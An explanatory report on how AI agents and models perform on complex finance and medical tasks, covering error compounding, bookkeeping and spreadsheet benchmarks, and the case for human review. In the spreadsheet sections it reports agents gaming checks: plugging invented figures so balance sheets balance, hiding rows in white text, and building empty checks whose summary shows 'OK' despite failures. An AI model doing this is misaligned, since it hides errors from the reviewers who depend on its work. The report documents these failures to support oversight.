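# Limits of AI reasoning on complex tasks in finance and medicine, and the case for human review

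## Complex work in finance and medicine, and what current models can do

A large language model (from here on, a model) is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, then trained further to follow instructions and reason in writing. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Banks and investment firms use them to read company reports and forecast earnings, and hospitals and clinics use them to summarise records, draft notes and suggest diagnoses. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*, from September 2026, advertises the company's GPT-6 Astra model for research, financial modelling and material for clients. Because a wrong answer in these fields can cause someone to lose their savings or their life, it raises the question of whether a qualified person should check a model's output, with the power to change or reject it, before anyone acts on it. This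 check is called human review, or human-in-the-loop review.

### Two examples of complex work

In a leveraged buyout, an investor buys a company mostly with borrowed money, repays part of the debt with the company's cash, and sells the company some years later. Before bidding, an analyst builds a spreadsheet, called a buyout model, to estimate the return. The analyst reads several years of the company's filings and removes one-off gains and losses to find what the business earns in a normal year. The analyst then forecasts sales and costs, calculates interest, tax, and the cash left each year to repay debt, and estimates a sale price.

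Suppose the company earns $100 million a year and the investor buys it for $1 billion, ten times its earnings, borrowing $600 million of the price. Five years later, earnings have grown to $120 million, the debt has fallen to $400 million, and a buyer again pays ten times earnings. The investor's $400 million has become $800 million, a return of about 15% a year. Now suppose the analyst overlooked a one-off gain in the accounts, and the company really earned $90 million. With the same growth, it sells for $1.08 billion. The investor's share is then at most $680 million, and the return drops to about 11% a year, even though every formula in the spreadsheet is correct.

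The medical counterpart is a patient whose diagnosis depends on tests that nobody has ordered yet. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reprints part of such a case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The patient had fractures and too little phosphate in the blood. Doctors first measured how much phosphate the kidneys were letting through and got 11.6%, when less than 5% would have been normal. That pointed to the kidneys, so they measured FGF23, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete phosphate, and its level was high. They had no reason to order a specialised scan for the source of the hormone until they had that result. The scan's strongest signal came from the head of the left thigh bone, the most likely site of a tumour.

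In both jobs, each step relies on the result of the one before, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Analysts and doctors both start without all the facts, and part of the skill is noticing which ones are missing. Some errors also do far more harm than others. An unnecessary scan wastes some money and an afternoon, while a missed haemorrhage can kill. An investor who turns down a good company forgoes a profit, while one who overpays with borrowed money can lose the whole stake. The outcome may not show for months or years, and by then few people will trace it back to a wrong spreadsheet cell or a question that nobody asked.

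### Agents, harnesses and scores

An agent is a model that works through tasks like these over many steps, using tools such as search, spreadsheets or patient records. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. It can change a model's score substantially, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same investment research questions under different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.0% with web search alone and 45.0% with six tools, including a database of company filings and a calculator. GPT 5.5 rose from 20.7% to 43.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing.

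FrontierFinance is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that lets researchers compare models with each other or with people. Its 220 questions require long answers that cannot be graded by matching them to an answer key, so finance professionals wrote a rubric for each question, a list of criteria (52 on average) that an answer either meets or fails. An answer that meets 30 of 40 criteria scores 75%, and the benchmark score is the mean of these percentages across all questions. Three models grade the answers by majority vote, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is also one of the models tested.

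Many models also write out their working before they answer. A reviewer who can see this text, called the reasoning trace, can look through it for the step that went wrong.

### Where a person can stand

A person can approve each output before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis and signs the order, or a senior banker reviews the spreadsheet before the firm bids. A person can instead supervise the system as it works and interrupt it if needed. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic study in which AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, took the histories of one hundred urgent-care patients before their appointments while a physician watched and could stop the conversation. Or a person can audit the work afterwards, for instance by checking a sample of last month's bookkeeping entries.

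Approval is the only one of these arrangements that requires a person to review every output before it takes effect. A supervisor has to notice a problem while it is happening. An auditor finds it after the money has moved or the patient has gone home, so an audit mostly protects later cases. Autonomous use means that an output takes effect without a person checking that case first, so a system that is only audited counts as autonomous.

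### How strong the models are in medicine

Models have little room left to improve on medical exam questions. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) already described their accuracy on MedQA, a standard set of such questions, as near-perfect. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* version of the 2024 study, provides better evidence of clinical skill. It compares OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments, one involving real emergency patients.

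For that experiment, the team randomly selected patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were then admitted to the hospital. The final analysis covers 76 of them at three moments: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency physician's evaluation; and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two attending physicians in internal medicine (fully qualified senior doctors) read what the record contained at each moment and listed up to five possible diagnoses. So did o1 and an older model, GPT-4o. Two other attending physicians read the whole record, including follow-up visits, to establish what each patient had, then graded the lists without knowing their source. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, both graders mostly answered that they could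 not tell.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

*Share of the 76 cases in which the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.*

This is a strong result, especially at triage, when the record contains the least information. But the lead over the better physician was small, at nine patients at triage and two at admission, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The physicians also worked from the record without seeing the patient. The sample excludes patients the department sent home, who would not be monitored if a diagnosis had been missed.

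The other experiments support the same conclusion. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview, an early version of o1, listed the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time, and it chose the correct next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where the question made sense. For the patient with low phosphate, its plan included all three tests that led the doctors to the answer. On five cases about treatment decisions, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference tools. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that nobody can cleanly attribute this gap to the model's superiority. The design partly supports the objection, since there were only five cases and the physicians' scores came from an earlier study.

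The advantage disappears on the measure closest to safety, the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each list included at triage. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider even when they are unlikely. In the teaching cases used by Brodeur and colleagues, the median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for attending physicians, doctors in training or the older GPT-4. Eighteen cases are too few to prove the groups equal, but the result doesn't support the claim that the model is safer.

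There is also some dispute about how raw the emergency data were. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Michigan Public in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Sivanathan and colleagues reply that even the triage record was structured documentation by physicians. Nurses in fact wrote the triage entries, but the objection still holds, because a trained person had already questioned the patient, measured the vital signs, judged the urgency and entered a presumptive diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues concede a similar point about the published cases, which clinicians select and clean up, so the scores may overstate what a model would achieve on messier data.

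### How strong they are in finance, and the newest models

Recent models largely master extracting a single figure from a company's filings, according to Zhang and colleagues. Performance falls steeply as tasks become more complex. An easy question in the FrontierFinance benchmark is how many people US Steel employs. A hard one requires finding biotechnology companies worth over $10 billion with late-stage trial results in 2025, ranking them by how far analysts' price targets diverge, and then analyzing the top company's share-price swings and institutional shareholders. The research system of Samaya, the company that built the benchmark, met 80% of the essential criteria on the easiest third of the questions, 63% on the middle third and 37% on the hardest.

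Samaya's system also came first overall, meeting 56.0% of all criteria, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 49.2% and GPT 5.6 Sol at 46.8%. Samaya ranked its own product first, which is reason for some suspicion, but it has published the questions and the grading code. Not every unmet criterion is a mistake, because two competent analysts can screen the same market and produce different, equally defensible lists.

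Those models date from the summer of 2026, and stronger ones have followed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest public model 65 points on a general index of ability, the highest of 74 models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind it at 60. The laboratories are selling these models for professional use. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences", and OpenAI promises "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

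Scores from earlier in 2026 give a rough lower bound on what the newest models can do on finance and health tasks. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0% on HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark, and Agentpedia lists it at 56.31% on Finance Agent v2, a test of financial research. On investment-banking tasks, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* reports 57.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 47.7% for Fable 5. These percentages measure different things. Mercor counts only the tasks an agent fully completes in one attempt, whereas FrontierFinance gives credit for each criterion, so an answer can score well on FrontierFinance and still lack the number a client needs.

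OpenAI's *Hebbia sees improvements in financial research with GPT-6 Astra* reports a more favorable result. In tests by Hebbia, an OpenAI customer, 99.5% of the excerpts that GPT-6 Astra cited were relevant to the question. A model, like an analyst, can still draw a wrong conclusion from a relevant excerpt.

### What a high score leaves open

Models tend to score lower when the case is less complete. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found them weakest at differential diagnosis, where a doctor lists what might be wrong, and stronger at naming the final diagnosis. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that two models answered every matching question on a prenatal diagnosis examination correctly, but the best model trailed the chief physician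 by up to 25 percentage points on questions about a patient's case. The drop is even larger when members of the public describe a problem to a chatbot in their own words.

Most research has not tested models under working conditions. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a systematic review by Bedi and others (2025), in which only 5% of 519 evaluations used data from real patient care. They also cite a review by Chen and others (2026), which found only 19 prospective randomised trials in real-world care among 4,609 studies. The AMIE study did involve actual patients, but only those who had a single complaint and whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. This was a sensible precaution, but it excluded the patients in whom a dangerous miss was most likely. Results on ordinary clinical text are also less impressive than examination scores. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises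 BRIDGE, a benchmark of 87 tasks from real clinical data, on which even the strongest of 95 models was unreliable.

An average also gives every error the same weight. Suppose a thousand people consult a system about a headache, and ten of them have bleeding in the brain. A program that sent everyone home would be right 99% of the time and would miss all ten. A model that flagged cases it could not handle would reduce the problem, but current models do so inconsistently. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time when it lacked the answer. Whether an output is safe to use unchecked therefore depends on how often the model is wrong on cases that nobody has prepared for it, and on whether anything other than a person would catch the error in time.

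## How errors spread through linked steps in accounts and financial models

A spreadsheet for a buyout can hold thousands of cells that depend on one another, and a company's books carry each month's closing balances into the next. Researchers call an early mistake that spreads through such links a compounding error. How often this happens depends on the number of steps, how reliable each one is, and whether anyone catches a mistake before other steps use it.

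### The arithmetic of compounding

If a task has n steps, each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would therefore finish a fifty-step task without error only about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the same formula to find how many steps a model can complete with a given success rate s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy of each step. For a success rate of one half, a step accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

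Checking has a similar effect. If a reviewer or a program catches and repairs each error with probability c before the next step uses it, a step is wrong only when the model makes an error and the check misses it. The success rate per step becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 0.99 and c at 0.8, the rate is 0.998, and all fifty steps in a chain succeed about 90% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
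|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99%, with four in five errors repaired | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

*Chance that a whole task is correct, if errors are independent and every step matters.*

The third row assumes a reviewer who never spoils a correct step, but real reviewers sometimes do. The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer corrects, and the false overturn rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. If the reviewer in this example also spoils 1% of correct steps, success per step falls to 98.8% and the fifty-step task succeeds only 55% of the time, which is worse than with no review. With a model this accurate, review improves the result only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about eight in a thousand correct steps.

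The calculation also assumes a check after every step. A senior banker who sees only the finished workbook has a harder job, because there may be one wrong cell among thousands, and it may have affected most of the others.

### Where the formula misleads

Errors often come in clusters. A model might misread the instructions on one job in a hundred, get every step of that job wrong, and make no other mistakes. Its accuracy per step would be 99%, but it would complete 99% of its jobs correctly, far more than the 61% that the formula gives for fifty steps. Clustered errors can be harder to catch, however. A second run of the same model may well repeat the misreading, and if it does, the two answers will agree and the catch rate for that error will be close to zero.

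Some errors don't affect the result. A wrong figure in a cell that no formula uses leaves the valuation unchanged, and occasionally two mistakes cancel out. Steps also have no natural size. Looking up a tax rate could count as one step, and so could preparing the whole tax schedule, so a per-step accuracy rate means little until someone defines the step.

The basic formula also treats the first error as fatal, but an agent that recalculates its workbook and finds that the balance sheet no longer balances can look for the cause. The formula further assumes that p is the same at every step, an assumption researchers can test directly.

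### Does accuracy hold up over a long task?

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Qwen3-32B performed best in this experiment, where it had to answer without writing out its working, but its chance of having made no errors still fell below 50% by the fifteenth turn. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until the sixty-ninth.

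The decline came partly from the growing length of the text and partly from the errors themselves. Sinha and colleagues showed this by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at that turn when the record was clean, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more of them.

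Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. Versions of Qwen3 trained to do so were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their reasoning traces did not refer back to those answers. The team then measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single turn while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula held, GPT-5's result would imply roughly one slip in 10,000 steps.

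This is good evidence that a 2025 reasoning model could carry out a long list of simple instructions. It is weaker evidence about accounts, where a spreadsheet does the addition and the hard part is deciding what to add. An accountant also can't disregard earlier answers, because the next entry depends on them. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

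### Books that carry their errors forward

At the end of each month, an accountant "closes" a company's books by recording the month's transactions, comparing them with bank statements and other records, and settling the final balances. AccountingBench, which the New York research team Penrose published in 2025, tested several AI models on this task using a year of records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant.

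Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the team's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Errors accumulated over the following months, until overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before fully working through the source data, then struggled to undo the entries. After enough errors had built up, they stopped trying to correct them.

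This looks like self-conditioning, but bookkeeping also spreads errors in a second way that better reasoning would not remove. A wrong entry in February changes the opening balance for March, so even a model with no memory of its February work would inherit the wrong figure. AccountingBench covered one company and the models of mid-2025, so its percentages are now mostly of historical interest. The monthly carry-over is part of accounting itself, so it affects newer models too.

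Newer bookkeeping tests cover more companies but a shorter period. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) built ten fictional companies, each frozen at one month-end, and had accounting experts write 160 tasks about them. The design cannot show whether a model drifts over a year, but the models of summer 2026 were unreliable even within a single close. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. Each model attempted every task eight times, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% completely right at least once. The scores probably understate performance on everyday bookkeeping, because the team kept companies on which three earlier models had done badly.

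Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. They attributed between 59% and 79% of each model's failures to reasoning and none to misuse of a tool. The models usually found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, but then made mistakes in later steps. In seven cases, a model reached a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it. Muse Spark 1.1, for instance, calculated a correct allocation of costs and then rescaled the weights. Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

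A practice task from the same benchmark shows how a reconciliation can succeed and still leave the books wrong. Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare a law firm's ledger of costs advanced for clients with the matching account in the general ledger. The two agreed at zero, and the model reported that the accounts needed no adjustment. But comparing the totals could not reveal that the firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an ordinary expense when they belonged in the account for client advances.

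In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), models had to reconstruct a company's journal entries, the individual records that make up its books, from evidence of its crypto-asset transactions. In the best of three attempts at each task, the asset quantities were always right and the amounts were right 97.8% of the time. Yet the best model produced a fully correct entry within three attempts on only 56.8% of tasks, mostly because models chose the wrong account or left out a line. Entries with these errors can still balance, so checking that debits equal credits won't necessarily reveal them.

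*FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on reconciling sets of business documents, writing the journal entries and producing a balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of 710 cases. The benchmark's software also applied each model's journal entries to the opening balances, which revealed a gap between the resulting balance sheets and the ones the models reported. Accounting software can do this addition without mistakes, so a firm has no reason to leave it to a model, but the software does not correct wrong entries.

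### Questions in which each answer leads to the next

Bookkeeping tests mix many kinds of difficulty, whereas *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the number of dependent steps. Its 200 questions take between one and six steps, and each step after the first depends on the previous answer. A question might require finding the liquor company with the highest revenue in a certain quarter, then the date of an event at that company, then a market figure for that date. If the agent picks the wrong company, every later search can work correctly and still return true facts about the wrong business.

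The team tested models from late 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and twenty human experts with the same public search engines. The last column below applies the compounding formula to each one-step score.

| | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 6 steps, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.0 | 84.6 | 64.4 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 70.2 | 31.1 | 29 |
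| GPT-5.2 | 83.4 | 56.0 | 19.2 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.3 | 65.7 | 9.3 | 41 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67.2 | 61.1 | 38.0 | 9 |

*FinHopper scores in percent, with each model reasoning before it answered. A wrong final answer can still earn up to half a point for correct intermediate answers.*

The human scores stay fairly close to the formula, as expected of people who make occasional independent errors, but the models' scores mostly do not. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best one-step score of these four models and the worst six-step score, and nearly all of the 9.3 points it earned at six steps were partial credit. Kimi K2 Thinking scored lowest on single questions and highest on the longest chains. With only 21 six-step questions, a gap of a few points means little, but DeepSeek-V3.2's fall from 86 to 9 is too large to be chance. A bank that chose between these two models by their scores on short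 questions would have picked the wrong one for long research tasks.

Wu and colleagues identified the first serious mistake in each of a sample of failed attempts. Planning failures, such as tackling the parts in an order that blocked later ones, accounted for 38%, and using the wrong tool or search terms accounted for 31%. In another 17%, the agent invented facts and then built on them, and in the rest it misread sources. So the typical chain failed because the agent lost track of what it was looking for. This probably explains why the one-step scores predict so little, since a one-step question requires almost no planning.

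An older benchmark of real office work shows a similar decline. The 172 jobs in *Finch* (2025) come largely from the spreadsheets and emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Human graders passed 38.4% of GPT 5.1 Pro's results overall, but 44.3% for jobs with one or two tasks and 23.5% for jobs with more. Compounding probably doesn't explain the whole decline. In a closer look at twenty jobs, the amount of work an agent had to do depended more on how intricate the spreadsheet was than on the number of tasks, so the longer jobs may also have been harder at each step.

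### Building a financial model from scratch

The most detailed comparison of agents with people comes from Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, a study by Kensho Technologies, S&P Global and MIT that happens to share its name with Samaya's benchmark. It has 25 tasks, five for each of five standard kinds of financial model. Besides buyout models, these are:

- three-statement models, which forecast a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow together;
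- discounted cash flow (DCF) models, which value a company by converting its future cash into today's money;
- merger models, which estimate what combining two companies does to earnings per share;
- lender models, which test whether a borrower can repay.

The agent has to find the company's filings itself and deliver a working spreadsheet.

Finance professionals with two to five years' experience built ten of the financial models, two of each kind. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each built another ten, also two of each kind. People then graded all thirty against detailed rubrics.

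| Task | Human expert | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger: Cisco and Splunk | 77.5 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Merger: Johnson & Johnson and Shockwave | 73.0 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| Three-statement: Merck | 67.6 | 73.8 | 36.5 |
| Three-statement: Rackspace | 77.4 | 49.2 | 67.6 |
| Buyout: Electronic Arts | 72.2 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| Buyout: Walgreens | 74.4 | 61.6 | 35.3 |
| Lender: Carnival | 79.8 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
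| Lender: MGM | 76.0 | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| DCF: AutoZone | 88.6 | 78.7 | 58.7 |
| DCF: Thor | 85.0 | 70.5 | 61.1 |
| **Average** | **77.2** | **70.9** | **61.8** |

*Grades in percent.*

GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so on two. The experts' main advantage was consistency. Their lowest grade was 67.6%, whereas GPT-5.4 fell to 49.2% on one task and Opus 4.6 to about 36% on two. The graders judged that one of the ten human spreadsheets would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's.

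The exact averages may be unreliable. A finance expert graded the professionals' work, while annotators with less experience of building financial models graded the agents' work under an analyst's supervision. The professionals were unpaid volunteers working without their usual plug-ins, which may have lowered their scores and slowed them down. The team also tried an AI grader, which gave the agents higher scores than the human graders did.

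Speed is the strongest argument for the agents. A person needed 18.3 hours on average, GPT-5.4 about one hour and Opus 4.6 about 43 minutes. But someone has to find the unusable spreadsheets, and grading took more than 2.5 hours per task. If a firm spent 2.5 hours checking each spreadsheet and rebuilt the unusable ones by hand, then at the rates in this study a spreadsheet would take about seven hours on average with GPT-5.4 and about fourteen with Opus 4.6. Repairs to the usable ones would add to that. The agents would still save time, but far less than the roughly twentyfold difference in the raw times. Most of the gap between the two models comes from the share of spreadsheets that have to be rebuilt.

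### What went wrong in the spreadsheets

Both agents were good at the first stage, pulling figures from filings and summarising the business. Krumdick and colleagues found that problems began when the agents had to turn this material into linked calculations. Formulas combined unrelated quantities or used figures from the wrong year. These mistakes seldom produce an error message, because last year's debt is still a valid number to multiply by an interest rate.

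Both agents also often typed in values where formulas belonged. Suppose a reviewer of the earlier buyout example finds the overlooked one-off gain and corrects the starting earnings. In a properly linked spreadsheet, changing that cell also lowers the sale price and the return. If an agent had typed in the final year's earnings as a fixed number, neither would change, and the reviewer might conclude that the mistake made no difference.

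Neither agent handled circular calculations correctly. These arise in a buyout because a year's interest depends on the average debt during that year, which depends on how much the company repays, which depends on the cash left after interest. Suppose a company owes $600 million at 10% and has $100 million to cover interest and repayment. Charging interest on the full $600 million gives $60 million of interest and leaves $40 million for repayment. But with $40 million repaid, average debt is only $580 million and interest is $58 million, so the company can repay $42 million. After a few more rounds, interest settles at about $57.9 million and repayment at about $42.1 million. Excel can repeat the calculation automatically if the builder sets it up properly. The agents often used incorrect or incomplete versions of the loop, and the resulting errors carry into the next year's opening debt.

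The most troubling failure was that the agents often made the balance sheet balance by inserting implausible, invented figures. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus the owners' equity, so when a forecast doesn't balance, the analyst knows there is an error earlier in the model. If assets come to $900 million and liabilities plus equity to $870 million, adding $30 million of "other liabilities" makes the check pass. The original error remains, but the reviewer has lost the one signal that would have led to it. In another case, an agent avoided a standard Excel feature by building about 88 hidden, unlabelled rows in white text on a white background, which also made the spreadsheet look cleaner than it was.

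The human experts' weaknesses were mostly in judgment. They forecast costs as a flat percentage of sales, relied on short historical averages when the figures showed a clear trend, or applied a constant growth rate without giving a reason. Their formulas worked, so a colleague could see the weak assumption and change it. However, a reviewer who habitually uses flat percentages is unlikely to object when an agent does the same.

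### Results from newer models

Several successors to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 have since come out, and scores have risen quickly. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) covers similar work, with tasks that would take an expert at least five hours. In its October results, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) scored 26.0% and its successor Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 72.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 came first at 76.7%.

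Errors still compound at this level. Nearly all the AI models did best on summaries of a company's data, where Fable 5.1 scored 87%, and worst on buyout and DCF models, where it scored 70%. Vals AI attributes this to the long chain of calculations in buyout and DCF models, whereas a mistake in a summary doesn't affect other figures. The tasks might simply differ in difficulty, but another result is stronger evidence of compounding. When Fable 5.1 built a workbook from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on its formulas but only 64% of the checks on its numbers. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even when one of those cells holds a wrong value, so many of the wrong numbers probably came from correct formulas with wrong inputs.

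In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They wrote 101 spreadsheet tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeler an estimated 33 hours, and ran more than twenty combinations of model and harness on them. A spreadsheet passes only if every answer is right and it meets nearly all of a long list of professional standards, such as clear labels and formulas that a colleague can follow. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 16%. When only the numbers were graded, the best agent got 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty right and 45% of the hardest. There is no human score for comparison. A bank might accept a spreadsheet that fails only on layout, but a wrong answer is a more serious fault.

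One task requires a daily forecast of a company's accounts over 3,653 days, a valuation, and answers to 130 questions. Each calculation is simple. A cost of $100 a day should come to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but an agent that divides the yearly total by twelve gets $3,041.67 for both. If an agent fails to subtract a $100 expense from the cash balance, the balance is wrong on every later day. Only Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly, and even its workbook broke after large changes to the main inputs. Seven other agents gave the company's share capital balance, $933.6 million, instead of the change in that balance, $26.4 million.

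Slips like that last one are now the main problem. Poeltl and colleagues traced every attempt with wrong answers to a cause. Among the stronger agents, which ran on Claude and GPT models, 85% of the failures came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgment, and only 13% from faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Among the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. One agent paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Another compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that left it out. The broken links and typed-in values of early 2026 appear to be becoming less common, but agents still misunderstand the task. One misreading can make a whole schedule wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, and the simple formula handles such clustered errors badly.

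Models also score poorly on shorter tasks. On GDP.xlsx, a test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* pages that requires models to answer questions using existing professional workbooks, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score at 38.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 22.9%.

The agents add checks to their spreadsheets, but Poeltl and colleagues found that many of these checks were empty. On one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. In dozens of workbooks, a summary cell could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. In one by Grok 4.6, the cell counted only checks that showed "FAIL" and ignored those that had crashed. A reviewer has to see what such a cell tests before trusting it. Even a sound internal check does little to catch misreadings,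 now the main kind of error, because the workbook is internally consistent but answers the wrong question. To catch these, the reviewer has to go back to the original request and the source documents.

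## Failing to look for information that is missing

When an agent misreads a request, a careful reviewer can find the mistake by checking the source documents. A fact that nobody collected is harder to spot because it isn't in those documents. Most exams and benchmarks supply the facts and test the conclusions drawn from them. A doctor taking a history, or an analyst looking for companies to buy, must also decide what to find out and when to stop. Doctors call it premature closure when someone settles on an answer before gathering enough information to rule out the alternatives.

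### When a question is worth asking

Choosing a question requires imagining the possible answers and working out what to do after each one, whereas interpreting a fact requires working out only what that fact implies. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer its value of information. A question has value only if at least one possible answer would change the action, and it is worth asking if that value outweighs the money, time and risk involved in getting the answer.

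Sivanathan and colleagues describe a hypothetical 41-year-old woman who tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, or that it began as she lifted a suitcase. Those details would suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal, but the tool never asks about them. It lists tension headache and migraine, adds subarachnoid haemorrhage when prompted, advises against a lumbar puncture (taking fluid from the lower back to look for blood) and recommends routine follow-up. Because the tool did not misread anything, a doctor who checked its advice against the recorded history would find no false statement to correct.

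An example with invented numbers illustrates the value of asking the missing question. Suppose the earlier thousand people with a headache, ten of whom have bleeding in the brain, report only the headache. If asked, nine of those ten would say that the pain peaked within seconds, and so would 50 of the other 990. Suppose also that an emergency scan finds every bleed, and that one missed bleed is as bad as 200 scans.

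| Policy | Scans | Missed bleeds | Total cost, in scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone home | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Scan everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask, then scan those whose pain peaked within seconds | 59 | 1 | 259 |

Without the answer, the best policy is to scan everyone. With it, the cost falls from 1,000 to 259, so the question is worth 741 scans per thousand patients and takes a few seconds to ask. In symbols, if C(a) is the cost of action a and x is the answer, the value of the question is

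min E[C(a)] − E[min E[C(a) | x]],

where each minimum is over the available actions. The left-hand term is the expected cost of the best action now, and the right-hand term is the average cost of the best action after hearing the answer.

Asking which side of the head hurts would have no value if the chance of a bleed stayed near 1% either way, because the doctor would order a scan whatever the answer. A question's value also depends on the stakes. If a missed bleed were worse than 941 scans, the doctor should scan every patient regardless of their answers, and even the question about onset would have no value.

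A set of questions is harder to value than a single question. Suppose neither a fever nor a stiff neck alone would justify a lumbar puncture for meningitis, but the combination would. Asking about either one alone has no value, so a system that looks only one question ahead asks about neither. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a formal result showing that always asking the most informative question can be a poor strategy.

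### Headache histories with facts removed

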